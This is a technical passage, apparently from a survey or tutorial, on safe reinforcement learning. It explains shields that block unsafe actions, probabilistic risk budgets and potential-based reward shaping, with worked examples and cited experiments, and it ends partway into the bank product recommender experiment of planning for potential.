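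For the water tank, the game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could raise the level to 100 and break the rule. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Checking only one second ahead would miss both problems.

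### Blocking and replacing actions

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about the action it originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can penalize the unsafe action, although this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Or it can credit the unsafe action with the reward earned by its replacement, in which case it may well learn to keep choosing unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

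This choice also affects how well the agent learns. In one test, a robot on a 15 × 9 grid had to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Versions that submitted one action at a time or received penalties settled on worse paths.

### What the guarantee depends on

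Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule while the shield is on, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking that action would leave a non-zero probability of a violation whatever the agent did afterward.

The safety proof relies on the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts this as a win for the controller, so the shield offers no protection from that point. If the water tank sometimes filled at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield also needs correct observations, and each run must start in a state from which the agent can stay safe.

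For learning to converge with the shield, the agent generally has to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, as with any safety automaton. The rule for choosing replacement actions must also stay the same over time. Under these conditions, any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield.

### When some risk is unavoidable

In many environments, no action is completely safe. If a robot can slip in any direction, a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe would often block every action. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) handle this case by keeping the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state during a run at or below a chosen bound p.

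The method first computes, for every state, the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any policy. It uses a slight overestimate, since an underestimate would let the agent take too much risk. Each state also carries a risk budget, which starts at p. When the agent acts, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, can't exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be below its smallest achievable risk.

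If H counts as unsafe in the two-route example, the smallest achievable risk is 1 at H and 0 at A. With p = 0.25, an agent that takes the short route with probability x needs an average budget of x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x, so x can be at most 0.25. The shield therefore allows the best feasible policy found earlier and applies the same limit from the first training run. Over 1,000 runs, this limit permits 250 violations on average, so a designer who wants few accidents in total has to set a smaller p for longer training.

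Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the bound holds during and after training if the designer knows the transition probabilities of the part of the environment that matters for safety. The 2017 construction requires the designer to know only which outcomes are possible. They tested the method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on tasks with bounds between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training in every task and earned much more reward than two standard methods for constrained problems, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

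The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield in most tasks, and much more slowly in both versions of Bridge Crossing. The shortest path to the goal there runs straight through lava, so an agent that ignores safety finds it almost immediately, while the shielded agent has to find a bridge or a way around.

### Training with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which they published with a software library. They added slippery tiles and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, and trained PPO agents with and without a shield, five times in each condition.

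In the first task, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and has a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With shields at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training despite the penalty.

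The second task has an opponent that tries to catch the agent. The shield is designed for the worst possible opponent and has a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent kept earning low rewards and getting caught.

The thresholds in the lava task limit the risk of each action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole run. If an agent takes 50 actions that each have a 1% chance of disaster, and could have stopped after any of them, every action passes a threshold of 0.01, but the chance of a disaster at some point is about 39%. The budget in probabilistic shielding prevents this, because the risk taken at one step reduces the risk allowed at later steps.

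The results also show shields under favourable conditions. The library generates the shield's model from the same definition as the grid world, so the model always matches the grid world. With a real robot, somebody has to write that model, and these experiments don't test how well a shield works when the model is slightly wrong.

### Why a shield doesn't teach the task

A shield can speed up learning by removing actions that would end a run early. In one task from Carr and colleagues, a maze with traps, an agent acting at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps.

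But in a task called Evade, where the agent has to get past a faster robot to an escape door, random actions behind the shield reached the door on only 8% of runs, compared with 1% without a shield. At that rate, the agent still needs 12 or 13 runs on average to get its first reward. The shield often had nothing to block, because most of the agent's options were safe but didn't help it reach the door. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) point out in *Safety Through Permissibility* that a shield prevents unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to solve the problem.

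Carr and colleagues' shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, states from which it can no longer be sure of reaching the goal safely. An agent that always has some chance of taking each permitted action is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal eventually. The guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes, and in a large environment a random search could take longer than any practical training run.

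Politowicz and colleagues block both unsafe actions and actions that can't be part of an optimal solution. This speeds up training, but somebody has to know which actions are useless. Shaping requires less certainty, because a wrong potential can slow training but can't remove the best action from the agent's choices.

### What happens when the shield comes off

An agent trained behind a shield may never learn why it should avoid the forbidden actions, since it never experiences their consequences. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the game Snake. At each crossing, their shield calculated the near-term risk of a collision and blocked dangerous turns. During training, the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. When the researchers paused training and ran the policies without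 a shield, the shield-trained policies had more collisions in most experiments.

One set of four agents had a reward that encouraged them to cut off the opponent. When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, and an agent trained with one won 698. Two other agents, which received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked, won 776 and 741. When tested with a shield, all four won between 906 and 925. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties helped so little because they punished turns that might cause a collision several moves later, which made it harder for the agent to learn what to avoid.

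Carr and colleagues got a more favourable result by letting the agent keep learning after they removed the shield. They compared agents that never had a shield, agents that always had one, and agents that lost it after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, either at once or gradually. The table shows violations averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield during training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
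|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the gradual version, the shield's probability of acting fell over time, so the agent encountered a few penalties while it still had some protection. The unshielded agents were also a weak comparison, because they often failed to learn these tasks at all, whereas the unshielded Snake agent played well. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. In both, removing the shield brought violations back, and the number of violations depended on whether the agent had a chance to learn from them.

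Shaping can make it more dangerous to remove a shield after training. Suppose a shield blocks the short route in the two-route example throughout training, so the estimate for "short" stays at its starting value of zero. Without shaping, the agent learns that the long route is worth 0.81 and still prefers it after the shield is removed. If the designer instead uses the optimal values of the unshielded problem as the potential, with Φ(S) = 0.9, the shaped value of the long route is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. This is below the estimate for "short", so the agent enters H on its first greedy run without the shield. Any potential with Φ(S) above 0.81 has this effect when the agent's value estimates start at zero. The designer can avoid it by setting the estimates of blocked actions to a low value before removing the shield.

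### The shield enforces and the shaping guides

A designer can use a shield and potential-based shaping together. The shield determines which actions the agent may take, and the potential influences which of those it tries first. If the shield is fixed, the agent learns in an ordinary MDP restricted to the permitted actions, and shaping still preserves the best policy in that MDP.

If the shield rules out every violation, a poor potential slows learning but causes no accidents. In the two-route example, the 0.22 bonus for entering H is harmless once the agent can't take the short route. The designer can then choose the potential solely to speed up learning. In Bridge Crossing, the distance to the goal along the bridge should guide the agent better than the straight-line distance, which would lead it to the edge of the lava, where it would get stuck.

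If the shield allows some risk, the potential still affects how much of it the agent takes while learning. Suppose the probabilistic shield lets the agent take the short route on up to a quarter of its runs. With Φ(H) = 0.8, an untrained agent is likely to take the short route as often as the shield allows from the start. With Φ(H) = 0.3, it will mostly stay on the long route until it has learned that the short one gives a higher return. Both agents end up with the same best policy, which takes the short route with probability 0.25. The shield holds both to that limit throughout, but the second agent is likely to enter H less often during training.

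## What makes one potential speed up learning more than another?

A good potential makes the right action look best as early as possible. If Φ equals V\*, the optimal value function, a single step is enough. The average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

E[R + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A learner that ignored everything after the next step would still choose correctly, although with random transitions it would need enough tries to estimate the average.

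A rough guess at V\* can also speed up learning considerably. According to course notes from MIT (2022), when an agent has to navigate to a goal, the designer only needs a reasonable guess that states closer to the goal are worth more. As the previous section showed, that guess can be misleading when a hazard lies on the shortest path.

### The ideal potential under a cost limit

V\* leaves out costs. With Φ = V\*, the only penalised step in the two-route example is the step to A, so the shaped reward favours the hazard at the first step, even though the best feasible policy takes the long route on three out of four runs.

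A natural replacement for V\* is the value function of the reward R − λC, where λ is the multiplier that solves the constrained problem, here 0.09. The short route is then worth 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, the same as the long route, so Φ(S) falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

| First step | Φ = V\*, trained on R | Φ = values of R − 0.09C, trained on R − 0.09C |
|---|---|---|
| S to H | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | −0.09 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
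| S to A | 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09 | 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 |

The mixed optimum requires this tie, but the agent still has to get the right mixture from the limit.

The tie comes from the penalty in the reward. The two potentials differ only at S, and changing Φ(S) changes the shaped reward for both first steps by the same amount. H keeps its high potential because the agent receives the penalty when it enters H. Penalised values lower the potential of states that come before a hazard. For example, if an extra state led only to H, its ideal potential would drop from 0.9 to 0.81.

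The ideal potential also depends on λ, which the designer rarely knows in advance. At λ = 0.05, the ideal Φ(S) is 0.85 and the step to A gets −0.04, while at λ = 0.15, the step into H gets −0.06. A designer who updates Φ along with λ must meet the conditions described earlier for changing potentials.

Including the remaining risk budget in the state, as the probabilistic shield does, removes the ambiguity. With a budget of b, the best return from S is 0.81 + 0.09b, or 0.8325 for b = 0.25. If the potential equals these values, taking the short route with probability x has an average shaped reward of

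0.81 + 0.09x − 0.8325.

This is negative for x below 0.25 and zero at x = 0.25, the largest value the shield allows. With the ideal potential, the agent can now identify the right mixture in one step. These results follow from the example's arithmetic and are not published theorems.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Real potentials fall short of the ideal, and the reward horizon measures how much they leave the agent to work out. Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed this measure in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*. It is roughly the number of actions an agent must look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards. A problem has reward horizon h if two conditions hold in every state that the optimal policy can reach. The best plan of h actions must begin with the right action, apart from a small chance of error, and the noise in the returns must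 not be too large compared with the gap between the best plan and its closest competitor.

Without shaping or costs, the two-route example has a reward horizon of 2. After one step both routes have returned 0, and after two steps the short route has returned 0.9 and the other still 0. Setting Φ = V\* cuts the horizon to 1.

A poor potential can increase how far ahead the agent must look to find the best route. Suppose entering H has a fixed penalty of 0.1, so the long route is slightly better, with a return of 0.81 against 0.80. Without shaping, the first step gives −0.1 on the short route and 0 on the long one, which already favors the long route. With the potential from earlier sections (0.5 at S, 0.8 at H, 0.6 at A and 0.8 at B), the short route has the higher shaped return after one step (0.12 against 0.04) and after two (0.30 against 0.148). The agent now has to look three steps ahead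 to see that the long route is better.

Laud and DeJong proved a bound for a simple algorithm that is given h. From each undecided state, the algorithm tries every plan of h actions many times and adopts the first action of the plan with the highest average return. It stops once it has gone enough consecutive episodes without reaching an undecided state. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a single start state and a maximum episode length.

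The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the horizon h. It also depends on how many states the optimal policy commonly visits and how hard the least likely of them is to reach, but not on the total number of states. With four actions and no randomness, there are about a million (4¹⁰) plans of ten actions but only 1,024 plans of five, so halving the horizon can save far more than half the work.

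They also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. They varied how long the agent had to wait for a shaping reward that had worked well before. In the delayed versions, the agent received the average shaping reward at the end of each interval. The table shows when the average distance over ten runs first reached 11 metres.

| Shaping reward arrives | Episodes needed |
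|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Faster feedback clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay because the delayed versions also gave less shaping reward in total. In those versions, the agent received one average per interval instead of a reward for each action. The increase is much slower than exponential, which is unsurprising because the bound describes the worst case for a different algorithm.

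Littman (2022) recommends rewards that make the optimal action clearly better than the others and that shorten the horizon. Potential-based shaping can help only with the horizon, because it leaves the gaps between the actions' values unchanged.

### How much a guess at the values can rule out

A different kind of bound depends on how accurately the designer guesses the optimal values. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) modify UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates transition probabilities from experience and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also receives the designer's guess, Ṽ. It scales the bonus by Ṽ and caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s), where β is at least 1.

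The main assumption is that V\*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s), so the cap is never too low. The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states, each state can occur at only one time step, episodes last L steps, and the algorithm knows the rewards, which are between 0 and 1.

The cap lets the algorithm stop exploring whole regions. Suppose the best action in some state returns 10, and another action gives no immediate reward and leads to a region where Ṽ is 4. If β is 1.5, no state in that region can be worth more than 1.5 × 4 = 6, so the second action is worse by at least 4. After enough tries, the algorithm stops taking that action and no longer visits states it can reach only that way. The number of tries needed is at most proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two actions, here 4.

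Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with always following the optimal policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading term is

LβṼ_max √(S_r A T),

where Ṽ_max is the largest guess, A is the number of actions and S_r is the number of states that the guess can't rule out. If the guess rules out three quarters of the states, this term halves. The standard bound has L² in place of LβṼ_max, so a guess that values stay well below L also helps. A second term, which grows only with log T, covers the cost of discovering which actions to drop.

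In their simulations, the guess was V\* multiplied by a random factor in each state. UCBVI-Shaped did best across three mazes, and most of the gain came from the cap. The benefit was largest in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal on one side, because the guess let the agent rule out the other side. It was smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Factors of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in mazes with few paths to the goal.

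These results show how much a guess at the values can help learning. They don't directly bound how fast a Q-learner with a potential learns, because UCBVI-Shaped never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.

### Do any of the bounds cover constraints?

Neither the reward-horizon bound nor the UCBVI-Shaped bound includes a safety constraint. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) does analyse how many samples model-based algorithms need in a CMDP, and *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violations. But these analyses don't include a potential, so they don't show how much shaping would speed up learning.

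With λ fixed and a shared discount factor, a designer could apply the unconstrained bounds to R − λC, rescaling if necessary. This becomes difficult near the right multiplier. At λ = 0.09 the two routes tie, so no cap can rule out either one, and the ratio of noise to gap in Laud and DeJong's definition has no finite value. Close to the tie, the number of samples needed to tell the routes apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so shrinking the gap from 0.09 to 0.01 requires 81 times as many samples. A bound for shaping with a learned multiplier would have to cover this case, because the best feasible policy lies at the tie whenever it needs to randomise.

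### Why adding a constant to Φ matters

Adding the same constant to Φ in every non-terminal state doesn't change the best policy or which states the potential favours, but it can decide whether an agent learns in reasonable time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* traces this to the starting value of the Q estimates, Q₀. The first update moves an estimate toward R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the shaped reward, so the estimate rises only if

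R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

A greedy agent repeats actions whose estimates rise and drops those whose estimates fall, so even the ideal potential can fail. Suppose the estimates in the two-route example start at −1, with Φ = V\* and no costs. If the simple learner tries the long route first, that route's estimate becomes −0.09 − 0.9 = −0.99. This is higher than the untried short route's −1, so the agent keeps taking the long route until it explores at random.

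On a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V\*, Q-learners with initial Q-values of −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Those with initial values of 0 converged quickly but took a while to settle, because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. An initial value slightly below 0 should fix this, and the paper reports that 0.01 did. That is presumably a misprint for −0.01, since the text calls the value pessimistic.

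With a table, the designer can simply choose good starting values. A neural network starts with random estimates, and training on some states also changes the estimates for states it has never seen. The designer can shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every non-terminal state adds b to the shaped reward of every ordinary step. If r is the usual task reward per step, the right shift is

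b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

The experiments compared different shifts. They used a table for the grid tasks and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, for the others. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole, and in Mountain Car, it rocks a car back and forth to get up a hill.

| Task | Potential rises with | Reward per step | Shifts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward at the goal | Closeness to the goal | 0 | Only the predicted one (−0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on Q₀) |
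| Grid, step penalty | Closeness to the goal | −1 | Only the predicted one, and not on every run |
| Cart Pole | Uprightness of the pole | 1 | 0 and below |
| Mountain Car | Speed | −1 | 0 and 1, with 1 best |

In the first grid task, a shift of just 0.05 per step determined whether the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. DQN was less sensitive to the shift. In Cart Pole, performance was better with any shift of 0 or below than without shaping, but shifts above 0 left it close to zero.

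The failed runs in the second grid task show a danger of large shifts. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 0 and a step penalty of −1, the right shift is b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The terminal potential must stay at zero, so the last step of an episode earns an extra 20, whether or not the agent reaches the goal. Some agents kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out. In a task where a crash ends the run, an untrained agent would receive the same extra 20 for crashing.

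The scale of the potential also matters at the end of a run. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give 0, and the value estimates start at 0, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. With a potential of 1.5 next to the goal, entering the goal would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which at first teaches the agent to avoid the goal.

### When a step forward earns a negative bonus

Discounting can also turn the shaping bonus into a penalty for progress when the potential rises gradually. When Φ is positive, a step that raises it by δ earns a negative bonus if δ is less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. Suppose the potential on a 25 × 25 grid rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, 48 moves away. With γ = 0.95, a step toward the goal from the halfway point earns 0.95 × 0.521 − 0.5 = −0.005. When Φ is negative, a small step away from the goal can earn a positive bonus.

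The 2025 experiments avoided this by using an exponential potential, 32 raised to the power of the original one. Each step forward on this grid then multiplies the potential by 32^(1/48), or about 1.075. The bonus is positive whenever this factor exceeds 1/γ, which is 1.053, so every step forward earns a positive bonus. In a task with continuous states, very small improvements still earn negative bonuses, but the improvement needed to earn a positive one is the same everywhere.

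### Using the agent's own value estimates

All the potentials so far need a designer who knows something about the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's current value estimates instead. At each update, the potential of a state is η times the highest Q estimate for that state, where η is a number the designer chooses. This requires changing one line in a standard program.

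If the estimates start at zero, the potential is also zero until the agent finds its first reward. The method therefore can't guide the agent to that reward, though it may speed up learning afterwards.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The best setting in their Atari experiments was about 2, about 400 times the limit, so the proof doesn't cover the results that make the method attractive.

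They trained DQN on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs for each of six non-zero values of η. The median score rose from about 45% of human performance to about 60%. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. This comparison favors the method, because the best of six settings will often beat a single baseline by luck.

Part of the gain may also come from faster updates. For a simple value learner, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With η = 2, the learning rate triples. The equivalence isn't exact for DQN, but a baseline with a tuned learning rate would have made the comparison more convincing.

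The method also gave promising results on a pendulum task with continuous actions. None of the tests had a safety constraint. Under such a constraint, value estimates for the reward alone would raise the potential of a high-reward hazard as soon as the agent discovered it. Estimates for R − λC would include the cost, but they would change with λ as well as with learning. The relationship between how fast the shaping adapts and how stable the learner stays is unresolved even without constraints, according to Bahrpeyma.

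### Asking a vision-language model

A model that can interpret images can guide the agent before it has found any reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give such a model a short description of the goal and two images from the agent's experience, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a smaller network to score each image to fit these preferences. The potential is this score, mapped to between 0 and 0.9 so that it stays below the goal reward of 1, and it is zero in terminal states. As new answers come in, the program retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

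They tested this on simulated robot arms that had to press a button, open a window or door, or operate kitchen appliances. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% over seven tasks, where always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

Even so, shaping sped up learning in all five tasks where accuracy was above chance, and in the button task it beat a hand-designed reward. It also helped a little in the two tasks where accuracy was slightly below chance. An earlier method that added the learned scores directly to the reward interfered with learning in three of the five tasks. Since both methods used the same kind of answers, the difference is good evidence for the potential-based form, although each result is an average of only five runs.

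Müller and Kudenko didn't test the method with safety constraints either. A model asked which image is closer to the goal would probably pick one of a robot on the icy shortcut over one of a robot starting the long way round. The designer could mention the hazard in the prompt, but it is unclear whether small models would give it the right weight.

### What a wrong potential costs in time

To measure how bad advice affects learning, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a fixed proportion of the time, and ran the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. More accurate answers led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% upward. Below 50%, agents tended to do worse at first than agents trained on the sparse reward without shaping, but even those given only wrong answers eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bad advice still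 made the agents explore more efficiently. This benefit may not carry over to tasks where exploring in the wrong direction causes damage.

The two-route example shows why recovery takes time. Suppose the penalty for entering H is 0.1 and the designer mistakenly sets Φ(H) = 5. The step into H now earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 3.9, and the next step earns 1 − 5 = −4. The short route is still worth 3.9 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.30, slightly less than the long route's 0.31. But a learner that moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward its target learns about the 3.9 first and about the −4 only gradually. If it already knows that the long route is worth 0.31 and then tries the short one once, its estimate for the short route rises to 0.39. That estimate doesn't fall below 0.31 until the 77th trip through H.

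With neural networks and limited training, the agent may never recover from a poor potential. *RECREG* combined shaping with safety rules, and in one of its experiments an automatically generated potential led a learner to settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

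## How can written safety rules supply the potential?

To build a shield, a designer must specify which behaviour is forbidden and how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. In *Planning for Potential* (2022), den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues reuse this information. Their method, planning for potential (P4P), searches the shield's model for the shortest safe route to a goal and bases each state's potential on how much of that route is left. The fullest account is a chapter in den Hengst's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023).

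Much of the earlier work on shields used tasks in which breaking a rule, such as by hitting a wall, also loses reward. In banking and medicine, by contrast, a rule often exists because breaking it brings a benefit. For example, an adviser who skips the required checks can recommend a product sooner. A shield that enforces the checks blocks the agent's quickest way to the reward, so learning may become much harder. P4P is meant to make up for this difficulty.

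### From a written rule to a safety game

P4P starts with rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step. ψ W φ, read "ψ weak until φ", means that ψ holds until φ first does, or forever if φ never does. The rules refer to labels, which are true-or-false statements about the current state or action, such as "the gate is open" or "the agent drives". Somebody has to write the functions that assign these labels.

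The thesis works through the example of a car leaving a gated car park. The agent can drive or push a button beside the gate. The rule is

¬drive W open,

so the car must not drive until the gate is open. Standard software converts the formula into a safety automaton. This one has three states: the gate has not been open yet, the gate has been open, and the agent has broken the rule.

The abstraction of the environment also has three states. The car is inside with the gate closed, inside with the gate open, or outside. Pushing the button opens the gate, and driving through the open gate takes the car outside.

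The program then combines the two machines into a safety game. Each state of the game pairs the car's position with the current status of the rule. The shield follows from this game as described earlier. At the start, the shield allows the agent only one action, pushing the button.

### From the game to a potential

The designer also names a symbolic goal, a label or combination of labels that marks where high rewards are likely. In the car park the goal is "not inside". For each safe game state g, the program computes Δ(g), the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach the goal using only actions the shield permits. The potential is

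Φ(g) = c × (Δ(g₀) − Δ(g)),

where g₀ is the start and c is a positive number. The potential is therefore zero at the start and rises by c for every step of progress.

| Situation | Permitted actions | Distance Δ | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, gate closed | Push | 3 | 0 |
| Inside, gate just opened | Push, drive | 2 | c |
| Inside, after a second push | Push, drive | 2 | c |
| Outside | Push, drive | 1 | 2c |

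The distance outside is 1 because the agent reaches the goal by taking an action in a state where the goal label holds. With γ = 0.9, the first push earns a bonus of 0.9c, and driving through the gate earns 1.8c − c = 0.8c. A second push is unnecessary, and the agent immediately receives a penalty for it of 0.9c − c = −0.1c.

Measuring distance along safe routes matters when the shortest route is forbidden. In the two-route example, S and A are both two steps from G, so ordinary distance shows no progress when the agent moves from S to A. If a rule forbids entering H, the shortest safe route to G is three steps from S and two from A, so the move to A counts as progress. H also has no potential that could attract the agent.

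The shield must work even with the least helpful response from the environment that the abstraction allows, while the distance used for the potential is based on the most helpful one. For example, if a customer has to confirm something, the search treats the confirmation as immediate. Den Hengst notes that if such a route is unlikely, the learner will rarely follow it and shaping will have a limited effect.

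A standard shortest-path search is a better way to implement P4P than the recursive procedure printed in the thesis, which doesn't keep track of the states it has visited. In the car park, pushing the button with the gate open can leave the game in the same state, so the procedure would call itself forever. According to the thesis, any shortest-path algorithm will work.

### What the rules cost the agent

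Den Hengst and colleagues prove that the best safe policy can't earn more than the best unrestricted policy, because the unrestricted policies include every safe one. In the two-route example, a ban on H lowers the best return from 0.90 to 0.81. The theorem compares only the best policies, so a shielded agent may still do better than an unshielded one during training. Alshiekh and colleagues found that their shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better.

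The size of the loss depends on the task. According to Den Hengst, safe policies should do as well as unrestricted ones when the rules leave the distance from the start to the goal unchanged, and worse when the rules lengthen it. Comparing distances is a useful first check, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose two doors are equally far away, but one opens every time and the other opens one time in ten. A rule that forbids the reliable door leaves the distance unchanged but lowers the expected return.

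Another theorem shows that an action that leads to a shorter distance has a higher Q value under the best safe policy. It covers tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and it assumes that the rules and the goal refer only to the agent's own actions. With γ = 0.9, an action that leaves two steps to go is worth 0.81, and one that leaves three is worth 0.729.

In this special case, however, the agent controls every move in the game, so a planner could find the best policy without any learning. Learning is needed when the environment's responses are uncertain or the symbolic goal only roughly matches the reward. The theorem doesn't cover those cases, so the distance is only a reasonable guess at the value.

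### Two ways to set c

The theorems require only that c is positive, but its size can affect how fast an agent learns. If the designer can estimate the largest reward, R̂, den Hengst suggests

c = R̂ / Δ(g₀).

In the car park example, where the reward for leaving is 1, c would be 1/3 and the highest potential would be 2/3. In general, this formula keeps every potential below R̂, as recommended in the previous section.

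The alternative is to estimate c during training. The program adds up the rewards the agent receives between one change of game state and the next, averages these sums and reverses the sign. The bonus for progress should then roughly offset the penalties the agent received while making it. In the thesis's example, the agent receives −1 on each of the first four steps and 20 on the fifth. The game changes state after the third and fifth steps, so the sums are −3 and 19.

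Counting only the first sum gives c = 3. If the average included the second sum, c would be −8, and the agent would earn bonuses for moving away from the goal. The estimate must therefore leave out the reward for success.

Many tasks give a reward of 0 until the end, so there are no costs to average. Den Hengst addresses this by transforming the observed rewards linearly so that none is positive, but the result then depends on the transformation. For example, if a task's only nonzero reward is 1, subtracting 1 from every reward would give each ordinary step a cost of 1, however long the route is.

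### The grid world

The first experiment used a grid world from Alshiekh and colleagues. The agent received a reward of 1 after visiting four regions in order, and 0 otherwise. It could also enter certain grey squares. Doing so broke the rules but didn't lower its reward, so the reward gave it no reason to avoid them.

Den Hengst and colleagues compared an unshielded learner, a shielded one and three versions of P4P. All agents used tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.95 and trained for 10,000 episodes with ten random seeds. One version of P4P estimated c during training, and the other two fixed it at 0.00001 and 2. The researchers calculated the true cost per step as 0.008, which implies a route of about 125 steps.

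P4P learned the best route quickly and significantly outperformed both baselines, which also found that route eventually. Both fixed values of c worked slightly better than the estimated one, which needed a short initial phase to settle. The two fixed values gave similar results, although one was 200,000 times the other. This makes sense for an ε-greedy learner, because when every other reward is zero, even a tiny bonus is enough to rank the actions.

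The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it isn't a demanding test. The abstraction was exact, so the search had in effect found the route before the agent started, and the potential reflected progress at every step.

### The bank's product recommender

The second experiment is harder and closer to real use. An agent talks to a simulated bank customer, finds out what the customer needs and recommends a product. The agent has 38 actions, and each state has 136 binary features describing the dialogue so far and the agent's estimate of the customer's preferences. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each turn and a further 20 if the conversation provides the right information.

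Den Hengst and colleagues took the rules from a real regulatory document and formalised them with two domain experts. They ranked the rules from hardest to easiest by how often an agent acting at random succeeded under each.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. After recommending, explain the expected result until the customer understands it | G(recommend → ((explain or recommend) W understood)) |
| 2. After disclosing the customer's profile, don't recommend until the customer has verified it | G(disclose → (¬recommend W verified)) |
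| 3. Don't deviate from the risk profile until the customer confirms the deviation | ¬deviate W confirmed |
| 4. Don't recommend until the customer's objective is known | ¬recommend W objective known |
| 5. Don't recommend until the profile has been disclosed | ¬recommend W disclose |
| 6. Don't recommend until the need for an analysis has been explained | ¬recommend W explain need |

The symbolic goal was "recommend". If each turn does only one thing, the shortest safe route takes at least three turns: explain the need for an analysis, disclose the profile and recommend. The potential helps mainly with rules 5 and 6, because these require the agent to do something first. Rules 2 and 4 depend partly on the customer, and the search assumes a helpful one. Rule 1, the hardest, applies only once the agent has made a recommendation, so the distance to a recommendation helps little with it.

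Den Hengst and colleagues trained five DQN agents per condition for 30,000 conversations each, and tested them on 500 further conversations after every 1,000. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. Accuracy is the share of conversations in which the agent provided the right information.

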